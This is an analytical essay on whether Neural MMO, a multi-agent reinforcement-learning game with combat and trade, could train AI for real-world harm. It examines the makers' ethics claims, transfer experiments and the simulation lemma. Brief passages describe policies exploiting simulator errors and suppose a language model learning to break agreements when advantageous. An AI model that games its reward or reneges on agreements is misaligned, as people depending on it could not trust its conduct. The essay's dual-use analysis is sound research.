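# Can abstract games with combat and trade train AI for real-world harm?

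## What did the makers of Neural MMO claim?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated city or a robot's physical surroundings. At every step, the agent receives an observation (what it can see of the environment's current state), chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Today it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that its actions bring in more reward.

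Much of this research takes place in simulated games. In *The Neural-MMO Benchmark*, a proposal for a public competition, Suarez, Mohanty and colleagues (2023) observe that training in the physical world often requires special hardware, costs a lot and is hard to reproduce. A game runs faster than real time, restarts on command and comes with a score.

Neural MMO is a free, open-source game world for research on large groups of AI agents. Joseph Suarez, then an intern at the AI company OpenAI, led the project, and OpenAI announced the first version in 2019. It is modeled on massively multiplayer online role-playing games (MMOs), in which large numbers of people share one persistent world, but neural networks replace the human players. These agents search for food and water, fight one another and, in the newer versions, buy and sell equipment on a common market. A standard game has 128 agents,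 and *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) gives the supported range as 1 to 1,024.

What the agents learn depends on the reward. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, gave each agent one point for every time step it stayed alive, and trained the policy to maximise the discounted sum

R = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, with rₜ = 1 and γ = 0.99,

which runs until the agent dies. The factor γ makes distant rewards count for less: a point that lies 100 steps ahead is worth about 37 per cent of a point now. Nothing in the formula refers to fighting. Agents take it up where it helps them to live longer.

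### The ethics paragraph of 2023

AI agents learn to kill and trade in Neural MMO, which raises the question of whether somebody could use the platform to prepare for real killing and trading. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) responds in a six-sentence paragraph under the heading "Ethics and Responsible Use".

The makers of Neural MMO describe it as an abstract game simulation with combat and commerce. An abstract simulation leaves out or simplifies features of the real thing. They say they included combat and commerce for "visual interpretability", so that a person watching the game can tell what the agents are doing, and that these elements don't represent any actual system of violence or commerce. They are "confident" that combat and commerce in the game are too far from the real things for it to be "a useful training platform for developing such systems". They add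 that they deliberately chose game-like elements to suit human intuition, and that these mirror no specific real-world scenario. The project's stated aim is research on understanding and advancing the capabilities of learning agents. They also say it contains no human data beyond code and documentation contributed by volunteers and some 3D artwork that the project paid for at market rates. This last claim concerns privacy and fair pay and has no bearing on what the game could train.

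The paragraph thus contains three separate assertions about combat and commerce:

- they represent no real system;
- they are far removed from real systems;
- the platform would therefore not be useful for developing real systems.

The claim about representation concerns the game's content, and anyone can check it against the rules. The claim about distance is a comparison, but the makers give no scale for it. The claim about usefulness is a prediction about what other people could do with the software. It doesn't follow from the other two unless we also assume that a training platform is useful only to the extent that it resembles what one trains for. That assumption is false in general, since boxers train with skipping ropes, which represent nothing that happens in a boxing match.

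The missing premise is about transfer, which means better performance on one task because of training on another. Researchers can measure transfer, and the Neural MMO team had done so within the game. In the 2021 experiments, Suarez and colleagues took a policy trained on large maps and ran it on small ones without further training. Its agents survived for 35 time steps on average, against 52 for a policy trained on small maps. On large maps, the policy trained on small maps did better than the one trained on large maps (73 steps against 57), although a simple hand-written combat program lasted 426. These figures show how hard it is to predict transfer from the similarity between tasks, even when the tasks are the same game on maps of two sizes.

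Suárez and colleagues report no such measurement for the claim about real violence and commerce. They report that their new engine processes about 3,000 agent steps per second on one processor core, up from 800 to 1,000, and they release a trained baseline model. But they describe no experiment in which anyone took something from the game and tried it on a task elsewhere. The word "confident" is therefore accurate, because it expresses the judgement of people who know the game very well, and it should be treated as a judgement. Nobody can test every possible misuse, though, and few readers would expect an experiment in an ethics paragraph.

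The stated reason for including combat, interpretability, deserves more suspicion because it explains only the names and pictures. OpenAI had already explained in its announcement that the attack styles were called "Melee, Range, and Mage for flavor". But in 2021 Suarez and colleagues described the combat system as a design for direct competition among agents. They found that agents rewarded only for survival learned first to forage, then to fight each other, and then to kill computer-controlled characters that do not fight back. Changing the names and pictures would not remove that conflict.

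The phrase "such systems" could mean only finished products, such as a weapon's control software or a program that trades on an exchange, or it could include any ability those products need, such as coordinating a team against an opponent. The claim is much easier to defend on the narrower reading. The paper also doesn't specify a standard for "useful". Someone who wants to build drone software presumably has better simulators to choose from, and compared with those, a game on a grid of tiles is close to useless. It could still be of some use for testing ideas with little computing power before moving to a more demanding simulator.

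### Before and after 2023

Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024) made a shorter form of the claim a year later in *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, which presents Meta MMO, a collection of small games built from parts of Neural MMO. Under "Potential Negative Societal Impacts", they describe the games as abstract simulations whose basic combat and commerce differ substantially from their real counterparts. They "believe" the collection is "not directly applicable" to building real-world systems that affect society. In the paper's checklist, they answer yes to a question on whether they discussed negative impacts, and add that the minigames are "substantially abstracted from real-world scenarios".

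This paper also argues from abstraction to harmlessness, but its conclusion is weaker and broader. "Confident" has become "believe", and the paper now denies direct applicability rather than usefulness, which leaves indirect uses open. The claim also covers any real-world system with societal impact, where before it covered only violence and commerce. Again the claim is not tested, as the experiments concern transfer among the minigames.

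The earlier papers contain nothing comparable. Suarez and colleagues (2019) ended with plans to let agents choose their own targets and did not discuss misuse. The limitations section of *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) covers network inputs and outputs, and computing infrastructure. The 2021 limitations section covers scale and the difficulty of scoring agents whose results depend on their opponents. The game had combat throughout these years, so the 2023 ethics paragraph reflects a change in what the researchers wrote about more than a change in the game. Conference rules on impact statements may have played a part.

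The makers' other statements about the real world fit poorly with the ethics paragraph. In 2020 Suarez and colleagues argued that, of all genres in the entertainment industry, MMOs produce the style of learning that "comes closest to learning in the real world". The competition proposal is more explicit. In it, they say the ultimate goal is "to integrate associated findings into real-world agents", and they call Neural MMO a computationally efficient setting for developing the methods. They concede that even their largest environment is quite simple compared with the real world, but say its level of abstraction lets them explore "the same qualitative properties" with a manageable amount of computation.

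The makers of Neural MMO use the game's abstraction to support two claims. In the ethics paragraph, they give it as the reason nothing dangerous carries over to the real world. In the proposal, they claim it makes useful findings feasible without preventing them from carrying over. Both claims can be right, but only if they are about different things. A method for training a hundred competing agents may carry over even if the game's content (tiles, wands, gold) does not.

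Research or technology is dual-use if it serves both a beneficial or civilian purpose and a harmful or military one. The ethics paragraph does not use the term, but a game can be part of dual-use research without resembling a weapon. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force's AI accelerator sponsored part of the 2021 research, and the Office of Naval Research sponsored part of the 2023 version. This support suggests that the agencies saw some value in the research despite its distance from real combat. It is not evidence that anyone wanted to train a weapon in a fantasy game, since American military agencies fund a great deal of basic research.

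### Four things that could leave the game

The makers' claim holds only if what someone takes from the game depends on the game's content. Otherwise, the game's distance from reality does not protect against misuse.

The trained policy depends almost completely on the game. In the 2019 version, a policy received a square of 15 by 15 map tiles, with some facts about the agents standing on them, and returned a direction to move in and one of three attacks. Cameras don't produce such tiles, and motors and stock exchanges don't accept such actions. Anyone who wanted to use the policy elsewhere would have to replace the network's input and output, and most of what lies between them concerns the value of forests and the reach of a spear. The experiments with Meta MMO also suggest that transfer is difficult. Choe and colleagues trained one policy on several minigames and found that it matched or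 beat policies that had specialised in a single game. They were surprised that this worked with only a handful of games, even though the games share the structure of their observations and many of their rules. They also remark that two Atari games probably look much more different to a learner that starts from nothing than to a person, who brings a lifetime of other knowledge. If success across such similar minigames was surprising, transfer to a battlefield is much less likely. The 2023 claim is therefore very plausible for the policy.

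**Methods and software** can carry over from the game to other uses, because a training algorithm has no access to what its numbers depict. Neural MMO was too complicated for the common training libraries, so Suárez and colleagues built PufferLib, which converts a complex environment's observations and actions into a simple standard form. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes how the same software now connects to Atari games, the dungeon game NetHack and dozens of other environments, usually with one line of code. *PufferLib 3.0*, an account of the software by PufferAI, the company Suarez founded, lists Neural MMO among the harder environments for testing larger networks. PufferAI also builds custom environments for paying clients, and its project page lists contributed environments named Drive and Drone. Nothing in that list points to a harmful use, but it does show that the tools are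 easily reused in other environments, regardless of how much the game's weapons resemble real ones.

It is less clear how much of this to attribute to the game. The 2023 baseline learns with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that other researchers published in 2017, so a would-be misuser could have obtained it without Neural MMO. The project adds speed, convenience and experience with large populations of agents. A fair risk assessment would look at those additions rather than everything the software can do.

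The makers' claim doesn't cover **a modified version of the game**, because they were writing about the game as they released it. The licence lets anyone change the code, and the makers encourage it. Suárez and colleagues kept the environment in Python partly so that researchers could modify and extend it, and the main new feature of version 2.0 lets users write their own objectives and rewards. In Meta MMO, users can also change the combat rules, market rules, terrain and winning conditions. These changes produce other fantasy games. To build something like a combat simulator, a developer would have to replace the tiles with real terrain and the attack styles with models of actual weapons. Each replacement would leave less of Neural MMO, until the useful part was the developer's own work. The original game's abstraction is a real obstacle because of the work it leaves to the developer, but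 that obstacle shrinks as programming gets cheaper.

The ethics paragraph does not address the problem of **general skills or dispositions learned by a language model**. The baseline agents of Neural MMO are small networks that start from random weights and are trained only on the game; the main layer of the 2021 model had 64 units. Meta MMO does use language models, but only to turn task descriptions into numbers that the game-playing network can read, and the language models are not trained on the play. If developers instead have a language model play the game and train it on the results, the weights changed by bargaining and attacking in the game are the same ones later used to draft a contract or operate a computer. No one has to rebuild the inputs and outputs, since both are text. Learning the reach of a spear would do no damage in that later work, but a habit of breaking agreements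 whenever that is advantageous might, and it could form in a game whose market looks nothing like a real one.

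## How are combat and trade simplified, and why?

Neural MMO's *Game Wiki* sets out the rules of the current version, which determine how far the game is from real violence and commerce. A standard game uses a map of 128 by 128 square tiles. Agents can walk over grass, trees and ore, but not stone or water. Time passes in ticks of 0.6 seconds, so a game of 1,024 ticks lasts about ten minutes. In each tick an agent can take one action of every kind, such as moving one tile north, south, east or west, attacking one opponent, using an item and offering another for sale.

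Every agent starts with 100 points each of health, food and water. Food and water fall by 5 points per tick, so an agent that finds neither runs out of both after 12 seconds. It then loses 20 health points per tick and dies 3 seconds later. These rates are far too fast to model hunger realistically, but they serve the game because no agent can sit still for long and all of them need the same food.

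### One fight

To attack, an agent makes two choices: a style (melee, range or mage) and a target from the list of agents and computer-controlled characters in view. The target must stand within three tiles. This holds for all three styles, so a spear reaches as far as a bow. Melee beats range, range beats mage and mage beats melee, as in rock-paper-scissors. The damage is

damage = ⌊m × A × 15 / (15 + D)⌋,

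where A is the attacker's offence and D the defender's defence. The multiplier m is 1.5 if the attacker uses the style that beats the target's main style, and 1 otherwise. The brackets mean that the result is a whole number, rounded down.

Neural MMO's configuration reference lists a default offence, before equipment, of 20 plus 5 per skill level, and a default defence of 5 per level. Two level 1 agents with no equipment each have an offence of 25 and a defence of 5, so a hit removes 25 × 15/20 = 18.75 health points, rounded down to 18. A hit with the favourable style removes 28. Six ordinary hits would kill a target with 100 health points if it did not recover, but an agent with more than half of its food and water regains 10 points per tick. Killing a target that stays above those levels takes twelve hits, or about seven seconds.

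Equipment can change this a good deal. Any tool adds 30 points of defence, so if the target is holding a fishing rod, it loses only 7 points from the same hit, less than it regains in a tick. Suarez and Isola (2022) explain in *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO* that the bonus lets agents that gather resources escape from poorly equipped attackers. Treating a fishing rod as armour makes sense only as a way to balance the game.

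The wiki's own example leaves out recovery. A badly equipped agent with 100 health points meets a well-equipped one with 75. For two ticks, the badly equipped agent loses 27 points per tick and the well-equipped one loses 18, which leaves them with 46 and 39. The well-equipped agent then runs, takes two more hits and has 3 points left when it drinks a potion worth 50. The badly equipped agent keeps chasing it but eventually gives up.

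Unlike real violence, combat in Neural MMO requires no aiming. In 2021 Suarez and colleagues described a system in which the fighters' skills affected accuracy as well as damage, but the current rules mention no chance of a miss. According to the game's version history, the update that introduced trade also brought a "simpler and more balanced damage formula".

Sensing is just as easy because the agent receives 23 numbers about each of up to 100 others in view. It never has to find a person in a camera image or tell a fighter from a bystander.

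Injury only lowers an agent's health points. The damage formula doesn't include the attacker's own health, so an agent with 3 points left hits as hard as one with 100.

Logistics exists in a reduced form. Attacks use up arrows, whetstones or runes, so fighters must keep finding or buying more. There are no laws, and the nearest equivalent is a rule that agents older than 20 ticks can't attack agents younger than that. Some computer-controlled characters can't fight back, and the rules don't penalize killing them.

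### One sale

Agents can train in eight professions, three for combat and five for gathering. Fishing yields rations, herbalism yields potions, and carving, prospecting and alchemy yield ammunition. To gather something, an agent walks over the right tile or stands next to it. The designers distributed the items so that agents need one another. A tree, for instance, yields arrows and, in 2.5 per cent of cases, a spear, which is of no use to an archer. Bows come from crystals, which otherwise yield ammunition for mages.

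Suppose that an agent has caught a level-3 ration and offers it for 8 gold. (The price is invented, but the rest follows the wiki.) The ration stays in the seller's inventory, and from the next tick every agent can see the offer from anywhere on the map. Two agents try to buy it at the same moment. Each has earned its gold by killing two level-4 computer-controlled characters, which carry 4 gold apiece. The software picks one buyer at random, moves 8 gold to the seller and hands over the ration. If the buyer has reached level 3 in any skill, it can eat the ration and regain up to 50 + 5 × 3 = 65 points of food and water, enough for 13 ticks. If nobody buys the ration, the offer lapses after five ticks, or 3 seconds.

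Most of what makes real commerce difficult is absent here. Buyers can't haggle; they can only accept the price or leave it. Goods and money change hands in a single step, so trades involve no contracts, debt or credit. Sellers can't lie about quality because every offer shows the item's true type and level. The software completes every sale, so buyers don't need to know who the seller is or whether it has kept its word before. To persuade others, an agent can send one of 50 signals per tick, but the signals have no fixed meaning.

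The rules do leave one way to cheat in a trade. Agents on the same tile can also give each other items and gold, and Choe and colleagues point out that the basic game allows such gifts between opponents. Two agents could therefore trade by exchanging gifts, and the one that received first could leave without giving anything back. This could happen only if the agents had managed to agree on a deal without a language.

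### Which omissions matter for harm?

An engineer building an armed drone has to make it find, recognise and hit a target. Neural MMO does all three for the agent, so a policy trained there gets no practice at them. The lack of sensing and aiming is a real obstacle to misuse, and probably the largest one related to combat.

The simplification is less of an obstacle for planning. A commander deciding which opponent to attack first, when to retreat and whether to guard the supplies usually gets positions and strengths from other people or machines, much as the agent gets them from the game. Researchers have turned the strategy game StarCraft II into a military planning scenario, which suggests that a game can be of military interest without realistic aiming. Neural MMO includes crude versions of these decisions. The agent in the wiki's example ran at 39 points and saved its potion until it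 needed it.

The lack of injury matters much less. It spares the audience blood, but a builder of weapons doesn't need the game to show wounds.

The absence of law counts against the makers' argument. It makes the game less like real combat, where soldiers have to spare civilians and anyone who surrenders. A simulator that included bystanders and penalised agents for hitting them would be more realistic, yet an agent trained in it would, if anything, be less dangerous. A game's distance from reality is therefore a poor measure of its safety, because it depends on what the designers left out.

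The omissions that matter most in trade are deceit and persuasion, because so much commercial wrongdoing consists of them. An agent can't learn to misdescribe goods in a market that displays their quality, or to default on a loan in a game without lending, so the makers have a strong case here. Their case is weaker on pricing. Agents can buy low and sell high, or hoard goods that others need, as real traders do with more information and at higher stakes. The tasks that Choe and colleagues use to evaluate agents include making a profit of 100 gold.

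### Reasons for the design

The ethics paragraph gives two reasons for the simplification, interpretability and human intuition. The technical papers give others, which probably influenced the rules more. In 2021 Suarez and colleagues wrote that the tile map is important for "computational efficiency and ease of programming". They also argued that a grid world need not be simplistic, since RuneScape and other commercial games with many players use grids and just smooth the animation.

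Speed matters because agents learn from enormous numbers of attempts. Suárez and colleagues calculate that one processor core can simulate about 250 million agent steps per day. At 0.6 seconds of game time per step, this is roughly 1,800 times as fast as real time. (They give 5,000 times, apparently because they divided 3,000 steps per second by 0.6 instead of multiplying.) A simulator that computed the flight of every arrow would be slower. Suarez and Isola say they are betting against physics simulators for this kind of research because such simulators are inefficient and hard to develop.

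Suarez and Isola chose a single global market for Neural MMO because it was easier to connect to neural networks. They also considered barter, local markets and direct trade between two agents, and write that such systems are "certainly possible to implement". Barter would need separate actions to request a trade, reply and accept, plus a new observation for incoming requests, and each deal would take three time steps. Local markets would add a block of observations whenever an agent came near one. Negotiation was therefore left out because of the size of a network's input and output, not as a precaution.

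The same goes for later changes. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*, a report on a competition that used the game, describes dozens of fixes to make the game fair and strategically interesting. In an earlier draft of the Neural MMO wiki, buyers saw only the best offer for each item and level, which kept the observations small. In the current rules, they see all offers.

The abstraction is real, but it is thus a by-product of other aims, and the makers had no reason to preserve it where those aims called for realism, as they sometimes did. Suarez and Isola introduced the professions because other environments did not reward specialisation "in the way the real world does". They do not claim to imitate the structure of human specialisation accurately, but they wanted the game to reward specialisation as real societies do, and they tested whether it did. In 20 simulations of 1,000 steps,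 each with around 100 agents, they compared hand-written programs that stuck to one profession with programs that spent time on several. The specialists gained experience faster and ended up with better tools and equipment. Suarez and colleagues had already praised MMOs in 2019 for "persistent social and economic structures approaching the scale of the real world".

One can still defend the claim that the game represents no actual system of commerce, since no country or exchange works like the game. The claim is harder to defend if "represent" covers the general features of an economy, because the game includes division of labour by design.

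### What users can change

The goal is the easiest thing for a user to change. In version 2.0, a task begins with a predicate, a short function that reads the game state and returns the agent's progress as a number between 0 and 1. Suárez and colleagues supply 25 predicates, and users can write their own with access to everything in the game.

One sample in the paper rewards an agent for killing other players. Each kill adds 0.06 to the agent's progress, with a bonus of 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the third, so progress reaches its maximum of 1 at ten kills. Another sample rewards one agent for the death of a specific agent chosen by the programmer. These goals are ordinary in a fighting game and don't suggest sinister intent, but they show how little work it takes to turn a world where agents fight to survive into one where they hunt a particular victim.

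The rules are nearly as easy to adjust. Choe and colleagues list the settings that users can change, including the damage formula, the reach and strength of each attack style, the gold that agents start with, the maximum price and how long an offer stays open. The developers have revised such numbers often enough that their own documents are inconsistent. An agent needs 10 experience points to reach level 2 according to the wiki, but 90 according to the configuration reference.

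A setting can only vary what the game already contains. Adding walls that hide an enemy, or loans that a borrower can fail to repay, would require new code.

The *Supplementary Material for Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) describes the platform as intended for research on agent-based intelligence, and puts all code and models under the MIT licence. The licence allows use for any purpose, so the stated intention is not binding. It requires anyone who passes the software on to include the copyright notice and the licence text. This openness is useful for an academic project because other researchers can check and extend the work.

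### Appearance, dynamics and interface

The word "abstract" can refer to three different properties of a game:

- **Abstract appearance:** the pictures and names do not resemble real things, as when an attack looks like a spell.
- **Abstract dynamics:** the rules by which the world changes leave out or simplify what happens in reality, as when a fishing rod stops a spear.
- **Abstract interface:** the agent's observations and actions differ from those of a real device or person, as when it picks its target from a list.

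Appearance makes no difference to Neural MMO's trained policies, because the software draws pictures only when a person wants to watch. The interface matters most, because real cameras and motors aren't compatible with it. The dynamics matter less than the interface but more than appearance, because they leave out physics and fraud but keep scarcity, rivalry and the advantage of good equipment.

Google DeepMind made almost the opposite choices in its first SIMA project, which tried to build an agent that follows instructions in everyday language across many video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that receives the screen image and a written instruction, and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. It learned by imitating human players. The researchers avoided games with extreme violence, including some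 that would have been scientifically interesting. They also agreed on behavioural "red-lines" with the company's ethics and safety teams, and excluded games whose content crossed them.

The selection was not especially strict. The researchers seem to have excluded games with severe violence but accepted fighting and theft in a playful setting. In Teardown, players carry out heists and have to escape before a timer runs out. In Valheim, they hunt animals and kill monsters. No Man's Sky includes trade, and players of Goat Simulator 3 spend much of their time wreaking havoc. Combat is also one of the skills the researchers tested the agent on.

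Abi Raad and colleagues note that an agent might pick up harmful behaviour or stereotypes from the games. This concern makes more sense for SIMA than it would for Neural MMO, because SIMA's network receives the pictures. SIMA's interface is also far from abstract, since it uses a keyboard and mouse, which other computer programs accept too. The researchers hope that the lessons, and "possibly even the agents themselves", will one day apply to robots. They kept the agent in a closed environment, whereas anybody can download Neural MMO's trained models.

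Simulated markets vary in the same way. *Continuous Double Auction* is the trading component of the AI Economist, a simulation for studying tax policy. Sellers state the least they will accept, buyers state the most they will pay, and orders expire after 50 time steps by default. Commodity exchanges use the same mechanism, so the component's dynamics are closer to real trading than those of Neural MMO, where only the seller names a price.

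A separate project, *gym continuousDoubleAuction*, trains agents to trade through an order book, the list of open bids and offers that real exchanges use. Its author's disclaimer says the software is for research and "never meant to be used in any form of trading", and refuses responsibility for any losses. The author doesn't predict, as Neural MMO does, that the software would be useless for the real thing. The warning about losses suggests a worry that somebody will try it with real money. It protects the author from claims by that user but doesn't mention harm to the people they trade with.

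## Can an agent trained in such a game act outside it?

The makers' claim is most convincing for the trained policy, the file of network weights that anyone can download. The policy could do harm outside the game only if somebody connected it to a machine or a market and it then performed well under rules that differ from the game's.

### Connecting the policy

In the full version of Meta MMO, Choe and colleagues give the network 12,241 numbers per tick, covering 225 map tiles, up to 100 characters, 12 inventory slots and 384 market offers, among other things. The network acts by choosing from fixed menus, with five options for moving, 101 for the target of an attack, 385 for buying and 99 for the price of a sale.

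A drone supplies camera images, satellite positions and battery readings. It accepts motor speeds or, if it has an autopilot, a list of points to fly to. To run the policy on the drone, a developer needs one program that turns the sensor data into tiles and characters, and another that turns "north" and "melee" into something the drone can do. Together, these programs have to do the finding, recognising and aiming that the game does for its agents. The policy only decides whom to approach and whom to avoid. It bases that decision partly on food and combat levels, so the developer would have to make up values for them.

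The policy was trained on offers of rations and spears, so it could not trade shares directly, although trading looks easier because prices are already numbers. Somebody would first have to decide which game item represents which share, and nothing the network has learned about the items would help with that.

Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) formalize the problem in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, which studies simulators that describe the world with far fewer variables than the real task has. Their method needs a known function φ that maps every real state to a simulator state, and a converter for actions if those differ too. They consider the first assumption mild for many robots, because existing software already extracts such variables from the sensors. This is a fair objection to the interface argument, since a developer can buy a drone whose person-tracking and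 autopilot software already does much of both conversions. The objection is weaker for Neural MMO, because the simulators in Deng and colleagues' robot experiments use quantities such as position and velocity, which every robot has, whereas no sensor reading corresponds to an agent's skill as a mage.

Their experiments also show that a good mapping isn't enough. In one, a small humanoid robot, NAO, had to walk through a maze. The simulator treated the robot as a point moving on a flat surface, and the robot's own walking software carried out the policy's velocity commands. The policy reached the goal in 27 per cent of trials. When the task was to kick a ball into a goal, a policy from a similar simulator succeeded in 7 per cent. A robot that stands firmly and one that is about to topple after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity but need different commands.

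The researchers then recorded the robot's real movements and used the recordings to correct the simulator, taking into account past states and actions as well as the current state. Policies trained in the corrected simulators succeeded in 73 per cent of the maze trials and 56 per cent of the kicks. A standard algorithm that learned from the recordings alone succeeded in 17 and 5 per cent. Even a crude, abstract simulator can therefore be useful once someone has fitted it to a particular robot.

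### What the simulation lemma guarantees

Suppose somebody has built the mapping, so that the game and the real task have the same states and actions. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning theory, limits how much the policy's performance can differ between the two. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1.

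A policy's value V is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average, with the discount factor γ. The two worlds differ in the probabilities with which one state follows another. To measure the difference, take one state, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities (the L1 distance), and let ε be the largest total that any state gives. If both worlds pay the same rewards, then

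|V(game) − V(real)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

The policy's values in the two worlds differ by at most the right-hand side, which is proportional to ε and grows very fast as γ approaches 1.

Choe and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, as the Neural MMO team had in 2019. A policy that earns the full reward at every step then has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which is the maximum. For ε = 0.01, the bound is

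0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5.

This ε is small. At most half a per cent of the probability goes to different next states, because the sum counts each shift twice, once where probability is lost and once where it is gained. Even so, a policy with a value of 80 in the game might have a value of only 30.5 outside it. For ε = 0.1 the bound is 495, which carries no information because two values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100.

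The formula exaggerates because it adds a new error of ε at every step without limit, although two worlds can't disagree about more than the whole of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap, the share of the probability on which the two worlds still agree. At least 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ is left after t steps. If both worlds again pay the same rewards, their bound is

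|V(game) − V(real)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For γ = 0.99, the bound is 33.1 when ε = 0.01 and 83.2 when ε = 0.1. If the same action in the same state never has the same result in both worlds, ε is 2 and the bound is 99, so only the first reward is certain. Nobody has measured ε for Neural MMO and a real battlefield, but it is presumably close to 2.

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound holds in every case, using two versions of a world with two states. In the first version, the agent stays forever in a state that pays one point per step, for a value of 100. In the second, the agent has a probability of ε/2 at each step of falling into the other state, which pays nothing and has no exit. With ε = 0.01, this happens once in 200 steps on average and lowers the value to 66.9. A simulator that leaves out one rare but fatal accident can therefore be wrong by about a third of the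 maximum value.

A policy that is optimal in the game falls short of the best policy for the real task by at most twice the bound, or 66.2 for ε = 0.01.

The lemma gives only an upper limit on the difference, so these large numbers mean that transfer isn't guaranteed. The true difference may still be zero. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an environment with a television that shows static in the background. A simulator without the static predicts the next image badly. But because the static doesn't affect the reward, every policy has exactly the same value in the simulator as in the original, which makes the simulator perfect for choosing actions.

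Dann and colleagues also explain why policies often fail anyway. Training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's mistakes. A simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, which the policy then learns to visit repeatedly. Deng and colleagues saw a similar failure when they moved policies from a point in a maze to a simulated four-legged robot. The policies had learned to cut corners very closely, which is harmless for a point but made the robot hit the walls. Neural MMO's rules give an agent many chances to learn habits that are useless elsewhere, and it may well learn, for example, to hold a fishing rod in a fight.

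### Moving policies within Neural MMO

Theory doesn't settle the question, so it takes experiments to answer it. Nobody seems to have tried a Neural MMO policy on a real task. The game's makers have moved policies between versions of it, but the interface stays the same and the rules barely change.

The 2021 experiments by Suarez and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer, the use of a policy on a new task without further training, between small maps of 128 by 128 tiles and large ones of 1,024 by 1,024. On small maps, the policy trained there lasted 51.86 ticks, the policy trained on large maps lasted 35.24, and a hand-written program that wanders at random lasted 28.62. The transferred policy's lead over random wandering was therefore less than a third of the other policy's. On large maps, the policy trained on small maps did better than the one trained on large maps, probably because training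 on large maps was unstable and policies got worse if it went on too long.

However, lifetimes are a poor measure of skill in this game, because the agents played against copies of themselves and better fighters shorten each other's lives. On small maps, the transferred agents averaged 1.01 kills each, compared with 1.00 for the agents trained there. Since each kill is also a death in the same population, almost all the agents were killed by other agents. These figures show that the transferred agents went on attacking each other as much as before, but not that they fought well after the move.

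The same team also varied the number of maps used in training and then tested the policies on new maps of the same size:

| Training maps | Lifetime in training (ticks) | Lifetime on new maps (ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.08 | 52.73 |
| 32 | 61.93 | 61.56 |
| 256 | 62.67 | 61.91 |
| 16,384 | 52.30 | 53.25 |

A policy trained on only one map survived for a fifth less time on new maps. With 32 training maps, the loss almost disappeared, which surprised the researchers because other games need thousands of levels. They suggest that each map contains around 32 starting positions with separate views, so 32 maps provide about a thousand different situations. The policy trained on 16,384 maps may not be worse, despite its low figure. Its agents defeated computer-controlled characters and took their equipment three times as often as the 32-map policy's agents did, and their lifetimes fell during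 training as they learned to fight. The researchers didn't control the length of training precisely, so small differences between the rows mean little. The experiment shows that variety in training helps a policy cope with more of the same kind of variety, but provides no evidence about changes to the rules.

Meta MMO changes some of the rules. Choe and colleagues compared a generalist policy, trained on several minigames, with specialists that had the same amount of practice on the game being tested. In the three games with full rules, the generalist had higher Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength from chess) in Survival and Team Battle, and did about as well as the specialist on a set of individual tasks. Practice on one minigame evidently helped with another.

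The generalist could also change its tactics. In King of the Hill, where agents need food, its teams spread out to forage. In Sandwich, where they don't, the same weights produced teams that stayed close together and fought as a group. The policy had practised both games, and its input included a flag for each part of the rules that was switched on, so this change may not show the flexible judgement that a military planner would value. The researchers didn't leave a minigame out of training to test how the generalist would do in one it had never played.

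Overall performance was also low. The evaluation had 63 tasks, such as killing 20 other players or reaching level 10 in fishing, and even the best policy completed fewer than 16 per cent of them. The opponents were other trained policies, which made the tasks harder as training went on. The low score still matters for misuse, because perfect transfer would only reproduce the level of play the policy had reached in the game.

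### Newer policies in other games

The Neural MMO experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used small networks. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers larger networks and many more games, and its results depend heavily on what the training task and the new task have in common.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on simplified versions of Atari games. Earlier research had found that agents playing Pong learn to watch the computer's paddle, which follows the ball, instead of the ball itself. Keeping that paddle still while the ball approaches the agent makes the game easier for a person but removes the agent's cue. In a study with more than 120 people, the human players improved on 13 of 15 simplified games, while the agents mostly got worse. Agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the standard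 algorithms tested, lost more than half of their score on 10 of the 15, although on average they stayed above the level of human experts.

Neural MMO's agents receive lists of objects instead of pixels. Such input makes agents less sensitive to changes in appearance, but they still depend on the game's rules. When Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that work with objects, changes of colour hardly affected them, but most changes to the gameplay caused large losses in performance. The best of them, which used decision trees, kept its losses below 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games.

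The best counter-evidence comes from systems that use one interface for many games. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, with an overlay showing the player's button presses. The network takes the screen image as input and outputs gamepad controls, so it can operate any game that accepts a gamepad. To test transfer, the researchers left one game out of the initial training, then trained the network further on that game and compared it with an identical network trained only on that game. The pre-trained network completed 10 per cent more tasks on average, in relative terms, and up to 52 per cent more on some types of task when data was scarce. This shows transfer to a new game, but the gains were measured after further training on that game, and the network learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement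 learning.

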